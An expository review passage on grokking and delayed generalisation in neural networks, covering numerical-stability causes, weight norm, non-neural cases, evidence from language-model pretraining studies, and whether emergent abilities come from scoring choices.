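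"Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability" reports softmax collapse, in which rounding errors in the softmax halt learning, in networks trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough data, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when the collapse began. With less data, the collapse began before test accuracy improved at all. The higher the floating-point precision, the later the collapse began.

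They tested two fixes. One, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1 / (1 − x) if x < 0

With this change, networks that had only memorised went on to grok on three standard tasks without weight decay. Their weight norm rose substantially during grokking, as it had in the network Kumar and colleagues trained.

The other fix, ⊥Grad, targets the growth of the scores. From each gradient g, it removes the part that points along the current weights w:

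g − (w · g / w · w) w

With ⊥Grad, the network can no longer lower its loss just by scaling up its weights. In a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113, test accuracy reached 100% within 400 steps, with no initial period of memorising. ⊥Grad therefore removes the delay, whereas StableMax lets the network generalise after a delay.

Prieto and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why weight decay is so effective: it shrinks weights along the direction in which they would otherwise grow. The reasoning also explains why some shallow networks grok without weight decay when trained to minimise squared error. Squared error sets a target value for each output, so a score that overshoots its target raises the loss. In the same settings, though, networks with more than one hidden layer still failed to generalise.

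Two more recent experiments connect this account to the weight norm. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained networks with the norm held at different fixed levels. The networks generalised at every level, but took exponentially longer at higher ones. The critical norm in *Omnigrok* therefore looks more like the value the norm happens to have reached by the time the network generalises than a threshold the network must cross. Layer normalisation changed the effect, because it weakens the link between the size of the weights and that of the output.

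*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) then separated the effect of the norm from that of the scores. Holding the norm 15% above its usual level made networks take 3.4 times as long to generalise. With the norm still raised, dividing the scores by a constant to return them to their normal size removed 83% of the extra time at modulus 59 and 89% at modulus 97. With squared error, raising the norm had about half as large an effect, and that effect didn't come through the scores. Under cross-entropy, a higher norm therefore seems to lengthen the delay mostly by making the scores too large.

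### Grokking outside neural networks

Grokking also occurs in some models that have neither competing circuits nor layers of features to change. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which predict a new case from its similarity to known ones.

The linear regression needed a contrived set-up. The model had one useful input and three irrelevant ones, and it trained on only two examples. Miller and colleagues set its starting weight to 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each of the others. It fitted the examples using the irrelevant inputs, and a penalty on large weights slowly reduced its reliance on them. The Gaussian processes that sorted examples into two classes grokked from ordinary starting values. Neither kind of model grokked without a penalty on complexity.

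Miller and colleagues propose that grokking can occur whenever a model easily finds a complicated solution that fits the data, and a penalty then slowly moves it to a simpler one that is harder to find. They tested this in small neural networks by adding random, irrelevant digits to arithmetic problems. The added digits created more ways to fit the training set by accident, and the delay grew roughly exponentially with their number. Prieto and colleagues made the training set harder to memorise by giving their network each number as a compact 14-digit binary code, which removed the delay.

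Delayed generalisation can occur without a penalty. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* describes it in logistic regression, a simple method of sorting examples into two classes. The delay occurs when the training data is almost linearly separable from the origin, meaning that a flat boundary can almost separate every example from the zero point. The cause there is gradient descent's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others.

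Like ridge regression, these models show a delay without forming a circuit, so the delay probably has several causes. In all these cases, the model quickly finds a solution that fits the training set so well that the training examples provide little further guidance, then moves slowly towards a better solution.

### How pretraining differs

Ordinary pretraining makes that sequence much less likely.

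| Condition | Typical grokking experiment | Typical pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A few thousand examples, repeated thousands of times | Very large text collection, mostly seen once |
| Weight decay | Strong, often 1 | Mild, often 0.1 |
| Training loss | Near zero before generalisation | Well above zero throughout |
| What the network learns | One rule | Many skills and facts |

The differences in data and loss are connected because a language model can't store all its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, the network in the 2022 division experiment had room for about 1.4 million bits, more than 40 times the roughly 31,000 bits in its training set's answers. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, would have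 room for only 0.18 bits per token. Its predicted loss of 1.97 equals 2.8 bits per token, so memorising could not have brought its loss close to zero.

Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on larger and larger datasets memorised more until their capacity was full, then memorised less and generalised more. They call this grokking, although they compared datasets of different sizes rather than stages of one training run. Their result resembles the critical dataset size, but with storage capacity as the limit instead of weight norm.

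At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, and a weight decay of 0.1 shrinks it by 0.01%. Weight decay therefore still pulls weights toward zero in pretraining, but more weakly.

### What survives in pretraining

The circuit efficiency explanation partly applies to language models. A language model can still have several ways of making the same prediction, some that need a smaller weight norm and some that are quicker to learn. But when the text is nearly all new, memorising a passage brings little benefit, so the model is less likely to begin with a solution that works only on its training data. Its training set as a whole is also far above any plausible critical size. The theory therefore predicts little or no delay for common skills. A rare skill that appears in only a few repeated documents could still be close to its own threshold, though this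 extends the theory beyond what Varma and colleagues tested.

They do expect circuits in realistic models to differ in efficiency and speed. They also point out that modular addition is unusual because it has no partial solutions between memorising the examples and learning the full rule. Language has many, such as learning which words often occur together before learning any grammar. A model that moves through a series of these would improve more gradually.

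Late changes in features can also happen in large training runs, but they would not appear as a gap between training and test performance, since most of the text is new to the model. A language model might rely on crude features for a long time before developing better ones. Training and test loss would then both fall late, as they did for Nanda and colleagues with plentiful data. *Omnigrok* and the experiments with output multipliers suggest that developers could shorten this delay by choosing better starting weights, but only if lazy training causes it.

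Runaway scores are the least likely cause to carry over to large training runs. A loss of 1.97 means that the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 14%. When a model is often wrong, overconfidence adds a lot to its loss, so enlarging all its scores would soon raise the loss. Rounding could remove the contribution of almost certain tokens to training, but it couldn't stop training as a whole. Language models can have other numerical problems, particularly at low precision, and Prieto and colleagues cite work showing that weight decay helps to prevent them.

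### Repeated data and fine-tuning

Pretraining may become more like a grokking experiment as developers run short of new text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes earlier results in which up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but the gains from further passes shrank quickly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on just 200 million tokens and found that held-out loss began to rise after too many passes.

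Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters did best with eight passes over the data and a weight decay of 3.2, higher than the value of 1 common in grokking experiments. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compared weight decays of 0.1 and 1. The stronger setting gave worse results at every budget when models saw the data once, but better results at large enough budgets when models trained repeatedly on the same 250 million tokens.

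The conditions still differ in important ways. Kim and colleagues used 8 or 16 passes in their best runs, not thousands, and they estimate that even an infinitely large model trained this way would have a held-out loss of 3.43. Their strong weight decay also prevented overfitting instead of producing a late recovery from it, as Pope would expect from good tuning. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) studies models trained on repeated data until held-out performance is close to its best, and also finds that results depend on batch size and weight decay. Its projection for a 70-billion-parameter model extrapolates far beyond the smaller runs it is based on.

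Fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can come closer to the conditions that cause the delay. The model may see a few thousand examples several times and fit them almost perfectly, which makes both memorising and runaway scores possible. The forgetting experiments also suggest that the model could lose its general circuit for a skill if the new data contains too few examples of that skill, because memorising them could take smaller weights than keeping the circuit. Fine-tuning runs are usually short, however, so weight decay may have too little time to remove the circuit.

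Near-perfect training scores don't guarantee that generalisation will follow. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes a transformer that memorised its training examples but still failed on a held-out combination after long extra training, and suggests that memorisation may be a stable end state for models with a lot of spare capacity.

Lyle and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a cause of grokking matters in more realistic training. They trained image classifiers on part of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on all of it for another 70. Networks that start on a small part of the data often end up less accurate than those trained on all of it from the start, because they keep features that suited the early data. The researchers closed this gap by raising the effective learning rate when the new data arrived, the same change that had triggered grokking.

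A similar method improved the scores of several game-playing agents that reused their past experience heavily, though it made training unstable in some games. This suggests that slow replacement of old features is also a problem outside arithmetic, especially when a network has to keep learning after its data changes. It doesn't prove that the cause is the same, because a higher learning rate can help for many reasons.

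## Whether delayed generalisation occurs in language model training

To find out whether language models generalise late, researchers have to study language model training itself. Several teams have done this since 2024, but each had to redefine grokking first.

### Why the question is hard to pose

In a grokking experiment, the training set and the held-out set come from the same table of sums. The only difference is that the network has trained on one of them, so a gap between its scores on the two sets shows memorisation. Pretraining doesn't allow this comparison, because the model sees most passages only once.

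A late rise in a benchmark score doesn't establish that a language model's generalisation was delayed. Language models train on web pages, books and code, while benchmarks use exam questions and programming problems. If a model's loss on pages about algebra levels off before its algebra score rises, the reason may be that exams are a different and harder task. An early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) may also fail a test because it can't yet follow instructions, and a later one may pass because the questions were in its training data.

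Pretraining text also mixes material that a model learns at different rates. The model may have learned nearly all it will from simple prose when it has barely started on mathematics, and the average loss combines the two. Any study of grokking in pretraining therefore needs substitutes for the usual test of whether a model has fitted its training examples and for the usual held-out examples, and its result depends heavily on both choices.

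### Induction heads form quickly, but without a delay

The best-known rapid change in real language models is the formation of induction heads, the circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured how much the models benefited from more preceding text by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 before the change, then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. At 0.4, the model gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In large models, the change came about 1% to 2% of the way through training.

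The new circuit made some predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, for example, the models got worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that an attention head could also use information from the preceding token, which lets one layer do what normally takes two. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their ability to learn from context. The team did not run this removal test on the largest models and had only about 15 snapshots of their training, so the evidence there is only that induction heads formed at about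 the same time as the improvement.

Induction heads formed during a short stretch in which the training loss improved faster. They support the claim that circuits can form suddenly in language models, but they are not a case of delayed generalisation, because there was no earlier stage at which the models fitted their training text but failed on other text. The grammar-following attention patterns that Barez and colleagues describe also formed during a sharp drop in the training loss.

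A long wait before a sudden change can have a simple cause, such as the length of the inputs. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified transformer and found that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would make the wait about four times as long.

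*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) makes the stronger claim that language models learn to copy from earlier text through something like grokking. In its experiment, the pretraining loss stabilised after 5 billion tokens, but copying accuracy surged only at 15 billion. Three models trained with different batch sizes all learned to copy after about 38,000 updates, although they had processed different amounts of text by then. The number of updates evidently mattered more than the amount of data.

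However, a stable average loss is weak evidence that a model has fitted its training data. Olsson and colleagues point out that the loss curve averages over so many tokens that learning arithmetic would barely show on it. Copying could also have improved late because it was hard to learn, without the model first memorising its data.

### Ten checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a language model whose training checkpoints are public. It has 7 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as the model in the copying experiment. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks some of them to process each token.

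The team studied ten evenly spaced checkpoints in four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and organic chemistry. In each domain they tracked the loss on 10,000 samples of pretraining text. They counted a sample as memorised from the checkpoint at which its loss fell permanently below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint and then tested it on benchmark questions from the same domain.

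The study found no global grokking, in which a model memorises most of its data at one stage and generalises at a later one. Different samples met the study's definition of memorised at different checkpoints, and benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the model had memorised enough samples. Mathematics and code scores required many more memorised samples than common sense and chemistry scores did.

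Li and colleagues then looked for delays within each domain. They grouped the training samples by the checkpoint at which the model had memorised them, and the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly. They paired the groups to make the texts in each pair as similar as possible overall. In the four mathematics pairs they present, accuracy jumped some time after the loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for samples the model had memorised later. They call this local grokking.

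### How the method could create the lag

The definition of "memorised" could account for much of the lag. Li and colleagues chose a loss threshold for each domain so that 20% to 25% of samples would count as memorised by the end. In chemistry, they tried thresholds between 1.5 and 2.0. A loss of 2.0 means the model gives the right token an average probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22%. A network that has fitted its training sums gives the right answers a probability close to 100%. The "memorised" samples are therefore texts that the model predicts comparatively well, and it may be unable to recite any of them.

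Because OLMoE was trained on most of its data about once, some samples could have met the definition before the model had trained on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that earlier work might have counted it as generalisation, which it is in the usual sense of the word. They would then have measured a lag between generalisation to unseen text and later generalisation to exam questions.

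The tolerance of 0.05 is also large relative to the effect of scaling. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, increasing a model from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters lowers its loss by only 0.10. A model could therefore become noticeably more capable while its loss still counted as flat.

Choosing test questions by their outcome can make the rise in accuracy look sharper than it was. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right at each of ten checkpoints. On the questions it got wrong at the sixth checkpoint and right at every later one, its accuracy is about 80% for the first five checkpoints, 0% at the sixth and 100% from the seventh onwards. The selection alone produces this apparent jump. The actual rule allowed one later error, but it selects questions in much the same way.

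This selection alone would not make accuracy rise after the loss levels off. However, Li and colleagues focused on samples that the model memorised early, because these left more checkpoints to study. The model will learn to answer most groups of test questions after it memorises an early group of samples, so even random pairing would usually show a delay. Random pairing would not explain why samples memorised later had longer delays, since fewer checkpoints remained after them. That pattern is the best evidence for a real effect, but the published curves for it cover only four pairs in one domain.

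The fine-tuning is the least likely of these choices to have created the lag, because every checkpoint in a domain received the same treatment. Each was trained for three passes over a set of instructions and answers, which for the mathematics tests were mathematics problems. The scores therefore measure what a checkpoint can do after extra training. If later checkpoints learned more from that training, it could have shifted or steepened the rise. Li and colleagues tuned the model because its raw checkpoints followed instructions poorly. In one domain they doubled the small set of weights that the tuning adds, and found nearly the same relation between scores and routing. This suggests that the relation doesn't depend heavily on that setting, but it doesn't separate the effect of tuning from that of pretraining.

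### Routing that becomes more shared

The routing results depend on neither test questions nor fine-tuning, so they are more reliable. For each memorised sample, Li and colleagues listed the experts that carried 70% of the routing weight in each layer. They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sample's list into another's.

Early in pretraining, nearly all samples took the same route through the experts. The routes diverged as the model learned the samples, then became more alike again after the loss had levelled off. The early layers changed most, while routes through the last layer grew more different. Pairs of one mathematics sample and one code sample showed no steady trend, so the model was sharing more of its processing among related texts rather than sending all text through the same experts.

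This resembles the hidden progress in modular addition, because the network's internals kept changing while the loss barely moved. The evidence about what the change does is much weaker, though. Nanda and colleagues knew what their circuit computed and could remove it, whereas Li and colleagues show only that routing and test scores moved together. The correlations between route differences and accuracy ranged from −0.93 to −0.98, but they come from at most ten checkpoints, and almost any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate strongly. Li and colleagues also proved a bound that links simpler routing to better generalisation, but it applies to a one-layer model with a fixed router, and the routing in OLMoE changed throughout training.

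### Grammar with and without exposure

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that the OLMoE study has no validation set, and that its fine-tuning leaves it unclear how much of the result is due to pretraining. They built a substitute validation set using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

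From each pair, they took the short phrase that contains the error and the words needed to spot it, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted a pair as exposed if either version occurred word for word in the training text. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens, and tested them every 100 steps. The lag is the number of steps between a model reaching 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and reaching it on the others.

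In the 60-million-parameter model, which they trained three times, five grammatical phenomena showed a lag.

| Phenomenon | Example | Lag in steps | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 100 to 500 | 2 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, verb varies | Paula references / Paula reference | 300 to 500 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, subject varies | the students perform / the student perform | 300 to 900 | 2 of 2 |
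| Irregular past forms | the mushroom went bad / the mushroom gone bad | 500 to 600 | 3 of 3 |
| Sentences with "there" | there is soon to be / there is willing to be | 400 to 500 | 3 of 3 |

A second set of determiner and noun pairs showed no lag in any run. To test for significance, Muckatira and colleagues randomly divided the pairs into groups of the same sizes 1,000 times. The random groups rarely produced lags as long as those in the real groups.

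The lag is therefore real, but exposure to the phrases may not be its cause. Phrases that occur word for word in 200 million tokens tend to consist of common words, and models learn common words sooner. Random division doesn't control for this. The researchers also searched the text from all 2,000 steps to decide which pairs were exposed, so a pair could count as exposed at step 300 even if its phrase first occurred at step 1,500.

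These models were also far from fitting their training data. The main model's training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.00 at step 2,000 and was still high at the end. Generalisation was late only relative to performance on easier examples, so Muckatira and colleagues describe it as an analogue of grokking, without the long plateau after overfitting. The improvement was not especially sudden. On the determiner and noun pairs in the table, accuracy rose from 17% at step 200 to 44% at step 400, 70% at step 500 and 90% at step 2,000.

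The five phenomena are a small selection from BLiMP's 67 sets. The team removed 19 sets because the models did well on them within the first 300 steps and another 27 because accuracy never reached 80%. These filters were necessary to measure a lag, but they prevent the experiment from showing how common such lags are.

### Two-step reasoning

Some experiments train a transformer on invented facts, a setting between arithmetic and real text. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model can combine two facts stored in its weights. For example, a model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing out the intermediate step.

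The experiment used 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, for a total of 40,000 basic facts. The training set contained all of these, along with many two-step facts derived from 95% of them. The model had eight layers and was trained with a weight decay of 0.1, a common value in pretraining. Its accuracy on the training set passed 99% at about step 14,000. By then, its accuracy on unseen two-step facts had reached no more than 9.2%, but it came close to 100% after about 50 times as many steps.

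This is grokking in the full sense, in a task much closer to what language models do, but it took far more repetition than pretraining provides. At the batch size used, the model fitted its training set in about 23 passes but needed over a thousand to generalise.

The model learned something narrower than its test score suggests. Wang and colleagues had kept the remaining 5% of basic facts out of all two-step examples, and the model never learned to combine these, even after 2 million training steps. The team traced how information moved through the network and found that the lower layers looked up the first fact and the upper layers looked up the second. A fact could be used in the second step only if it was also stored in the upper layers, and training did not push the model to store facts there unless an example used them in that step.

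The model did better when it had to compare two entities, for example by age. It again generalised only after long overfitting, but it also succeeded with facts it had never used in a comparison. It could look up both ages at once in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

Wang and colleagues also challenge the idea of a critical dataset size. When they added entities but kept the same number of two-step facts per basic fact, the delay in generalising, relative to fitting the training set, hardly changed. Raising the ratio of two-step to basic facts shortened the delay. With 18 two-step facts for each basic fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen combinations before it had finished fitting the training set.

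The ratio of two-step to basic facts matters because it affects how much more a model must store to memorise than to generalise. Two-step examples use 95% of the basic facts, or 38,000. At the main run's ratio of 7.2 two-step facts for each basic fact, memorising both kinds means storing 311,600 facts. The general circuit needs at most two copies of the basic facts, or 76,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, so the general circuit's relative advantage stays the same. But in modular addition, the rule covers new sums without extra storage, so more examples always favour it. Circuit efficiency can explain both results, but the threshold for language-like knowledge may depend on how often a text combines facts rather than on how much text there is.

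*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes Wang and colleagues' inference that the model mostly memorised two-step answers directly before grokking. Its experiments used a transformer that reuses the same weights in successive layers. On the kinds of facts it had trained on, a model that had not grokked already followed the same reasoning path as one that had. In this account, grokking fits memorised facts into a structure that already exists. Some models also grokked without using the general circuit, so late success on a test doesn't prove that the circuit has formed.

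### 1.5 million steps without a correct sum

*Too Big to Think* describes a transformer with 10.6 million parameters that was trained to add and subtract single digits but never generalised. The training set contained every such problem except 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. After 1.5 million steps, the model answered none of 40 held-out problems correctly, while a model with 1,460 parameters got all 40 right in a much shorter run.

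The 40 problems were only four distinct problems, each tried ten times, and the long run was done only once. The long run was also a weaker test than its length suggests. The learning rate was at most 0.000001 and the weight decay 0.1, so weight decay would have shrunk the weights by at most 14% over all 1.5 million steps. In the modular addition run of Nanda and colleagues, it did as much in about 150 steps. If grokking depends on weight decay removing memorised answers, that process had hardly begun in this model.

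The comparison between sizes is more informative, because models with about 5,000 and 20,000 parameters also failed with the same learning rate as the smallest one. They had enough capacity to memorise the 196 training problems, and the smallest may not have had enough. The smallest model's success was still limited. It got no additions right and under 5% of subtractions on problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single digits. When the training data also included 50 facts about capital cities, no model of any size solved the held-out problems.

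### A stage that the smaller model skips

Li and Webb (2026) compare sizes more carefully in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*. Their networks had to recognise a pattern in arbitrary symbols and continue it. If the symbols were words, "cat dog dog, sun moon" would continue with "moon", because the first group has the form ABB, and "cat dog cat, sun moon" would continue with "sun".

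A network could solve this by representing the pattern separately from the symbols that fill it, which Li and Webb call a symbolic mechanism. To test for one, they recorded the network's average internal activity at the third symbol for ABA prompts and for ABB prompts. They then ran the network on a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average from its activity and added the ABB average. If the network relies on an abstract representation of the pattern, it should now answer as though the prompt were ABB. The flip rate is the share of prompts where this happens.

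With 50 symbols, they compared networks of two sizes.

| Network | Parameters | Flip rate when accuracy reached 95% | When the mechanism formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 85.9 million | 0% | About 6.5 times later |
| 2 layers | 0.53 million | 96% | Together with accuracy |

The larger network first found a solution that worked without the symbolic mechanism, and developed the mechanism only with much more training. The smaller network took more steps to solve the task, but it already had the mechanism when it first succeeded. Li and Webb suggest that the larger network's first solution relied on simple statistics of the symbols, and that the smaller network lacked the capacity for it.

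The larger network did not grok in the usual sense. Its first solution already worked on new prompts, and the training used no weight decay. The mechanism developed some time after the ability, whereas in modular addition the circuit grew before test accuracy rose. Accuracy on ordinary prompts could not reveal the change. In a related experiment with 100 symbols, each symbol always played the same role during training. The networks did almost perfectly on prompts that kept those roles but failed when Li and Webb swapped the roles.

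This is a serious problem for using small networks to study larger ones. Anyone who studied only the half-million-parameter network would conclude that solving the task and forming the mechanism happen together, and would have no reason to suspect that a larger network could solve the task for a long time by other means. The larger network was no slower to learn the task, but its ability to solve it another way added a stage to its training.

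The result comes from one task and two networks that differ in depth, width and number of attention heads. It also depends on the data. With 500 or more symbols, the large network became accurate and developed the mechanism at the same time, and with 100 symbols, training on ten patterns instead of two had nearly the same effect. Language as a whole is far more varied than this task, but a particular skill may appear in only a few forms, and a large model could rely on a shortcut for longer when learning such a skill.

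### A rule that small models lose

A small model can also go through a stage that larger ones do not. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained an 11.5-million-parameter model on web text and tested whether it predicted "she" after a phrase such as "Sue cried because". By step 925 it rated "she" more likely than "he" in 94% of held-out cases. By step 3,500 its score had fallen close to zero, though it still scored perfectly on "Tom cried because". The change was not visible in the training loss.

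Varma and colleagues had produced a similar loss of generalisation by removing training examples, but here the training data stayed the same throughout. The model had learned that "he" is more common than "she" in web text, and this preference gradually overrode the rule. On simple stories, in which "she" follows girls' names much more often, the rule survived in all nine runs. Li and Sreedhar also weakened a different rule, the use of "an" before vowels, by replacing "an" with "a" in the stories. As they replaced it more often, final accuracy fell from 96% to zero.

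They then tested the pronoun rule on public checkpoints of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Every model learned the rule early in training. The smaller ones then lost it, and the smallest model's performance fell the most, but models with 410 million parameters or more kept it. The 11.5-million-parameter model had also lost the rule, so extrapolating from it alone would have been wrong for the larger Pythia models.

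## Why some abilities appear suddenly as models grow

The jumps in ability between smaller and larger language models have two competing explanations. One extends the study of grokking to networks of different sizes, and is that a large network may be able to learn a general rule where a smaller one only memorises. The other is that many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, which can make steady improvement look like a jump. A finer score could help distinguish the two, because it would show gradual improvement if the scoring causes the apparent jump, but might show none beforehand if the jump happens inside the model.

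### Competing circuits in networks of different sizes

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on circuit efficiency, Varma and colleagues' explanation of how the amount of training data determines whether a network memorises or learns a rule. Huang and colleagues also varied the network's size.

Researchers trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, using seven widths from 32 to 64 and between 2,000 and 4,000 training sums, with 11 runs of each combination. Every network soon fitted its training sums. The critical dataset size, meaning the number of training sums a network needed before it could also solve new ones, fell as the networks grew. Networks of width 64 solved nearly all new sums after training on 3,000, while those of width 32 needed 4,000.

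They then measured how much networks of different widths could memorise by training them on all 12,769 sums with random answers, which no rule can predict. Wider networks learned a larger share of the answers.

As models grow, one quantity falls and the other rises, so they cross. Huang and colleagues distinguish four outcomes, depending on whether the training set is larger or smaller than each quantity.

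| Regime | Size of the training set | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | Too large to memorise | Memorises part of it, then learns some of the rule, which improves training and test accuracy together |
| Ungrokking | Small enough to memorise, below the critical size | Only memorises |
| Semi-grokking | Small enough to memorise, near the critical size | Memorises, then generalises partly |
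| Grokking | Small enough to memorise, above the critical size | Memorises, then generalises fully |

"Ungrokking" here includes networks that never learned the rule, whereas Varma and colleagues used the word for networks that lost it. Some runs at the same setting also never showed progression. In progression, the network can't memorise everything, so its training loss is still high, and it moves towards the rule because the rule lowers that loss. In grokking, weight decay pushes the network towards the rule instead. Consistent with this, the weights grew during progression and shrank during grokking.

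The scheme also explains double descent over model size. With 2,600 training sums, accuracy on new sums first rose with width, fell to zero between widths 24 and 40, and then rose again. The smallest networks couldn't memorise the training set, so they had to learn some of the rule. Mid-sized networks could memorise it, and did so instead of learning the rule. For the widest networks, the critical dataset size had dropped far enough for learning the rule to become competitive with memorising. With 4,000 or 5,000 training sums, accuracy did not dip.

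Huang and colleagues predicted that a harder rule would raise the critical dataset size and deepen the dip. They tested this with (a + b)² modulo 113 and 3,000 examples. Accuracy fell to zero at width 24, whereas with plain addition and the same amount of data it had not fallen to zero at any width. This is good evidence for the scheme in modular arithmetic, but the scheme assumes the two trends and doesn't explain why a wider network needs fewer examples.

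### Mixing addition with random answers

The team trained networks on two tasks at once to produce something like an emergent ability. The first task was 3,000 ordinary sums modulo 113, and the second was 3,000 to 6,000 subtractions with random answers, which a network can only memorise. A plus or minus sign marked which task each problem belonged to. The networks ranged from one layer of width 64 to eight layers of width 1,024.

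When the training data also included subtractions with random answers, accuracy on new sums stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger than one that could learn addition when trained on it alone. Huang and colleagues attribute this to competition for capacity. No rule can replace the random answers, so the network keeps using its capacity to memorise. It can learn the rule for addition only when it has far more capacity than its training data requires.

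A further experiment supported this. When the network's feed-forward layers were split into two parts, and each task was sent through its own part, addition appeared in much smaller networks.

They extend the argument by analogy to language models, which also have to remember a vast number of facts during pretraining while they develop general skills such as reasoning. Perhaps the facts crowd out the skills in small models, and the skills appear once a model is large enough for both.

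The first weak step is the appeal to capacity. Storing a random answer out of 113 takes about 6.8 bits, so storing 3,000 sums and 6,000 random subtractions takes about 61,000 bits. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated for GPT-style models, about 17,000 parameters would be enough. The smallest network in the experiment probably had around 50,000, and the networks that finally learned addition had tens of millions. Changing the number of random subtractions also made little difference to the network size at which addition appeared, but it should have made a large difference if the networks were short of storage. Interference between the tasks seems a better explanation, and it also fits the split-layer experiment, since dividing a layer separates the tasks without adding storage.

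The figure of 1,570 is also less reliable than it looks. Huang and colleagues did three runs at each size and reported the best. If half of all runs succeed at some size, at least one of three will succeed seven times in eight, so reporting the best run hides how often networks fail and can make the rise look steeper. The larger networks were also deeper as well as wider, and either change could have mattered. The largest network had only about 2,000 times as many parameters in its layers as the smallest, so the jump seems to come near the top of the range, and the results show little of what happens beyond it.

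The weakest step in Huang and colleagues' argument is extending it to language models. They offer no experiment to support this, and they acknowledge that they studied only algorithmic tasks. Facts in real text are far from random, and learning one often helps with others. A language model also sees most of its text only once, so it can't just memorise a few thousand sums. Their experiment shows that unrelated material can delay a skill until a network is far larger than the skill itself requires, but whether this happens in pretraining is an open question.

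### When the scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many published jumps come from how researchers chose to score the models. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

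| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Share of answers with all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Accuracy per token improves by less than a quarter from the first row to the last, while the score rises more than eightfold. The number of wrong tokens tracks the model's progress much more closely. Treating token errors as independent is a simplification, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because one mistake often leads to another.

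Small tests make the jump look even sharper. If answers are ten tokens long, a model that gets half its tokens right would answer about one question in 1,024 completely correctly. On a test of 200 questions, it would most likely score zero and appear to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models in the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, the share of exactly correct answers jumped at the largest sizes. The researchers then scored the same outputs by how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, and found that performance improved steadily with model size. When they went back to counting only exact answers but added many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

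They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported in it appeared under just two scores, one that gives credit for an exact match and one that gives credit for assigning the highest probability to the right option. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tests used those scores. Better evidence comes from tasks where Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps in multiple-choice accuracy. The jumps disappeared when they rescored these tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's probabilities.

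Finally, the researchers created sudden jumps in ability on purpose. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly with size. But when the researchers counted only the images whose reconstruction error fell below a fixed cutoff, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

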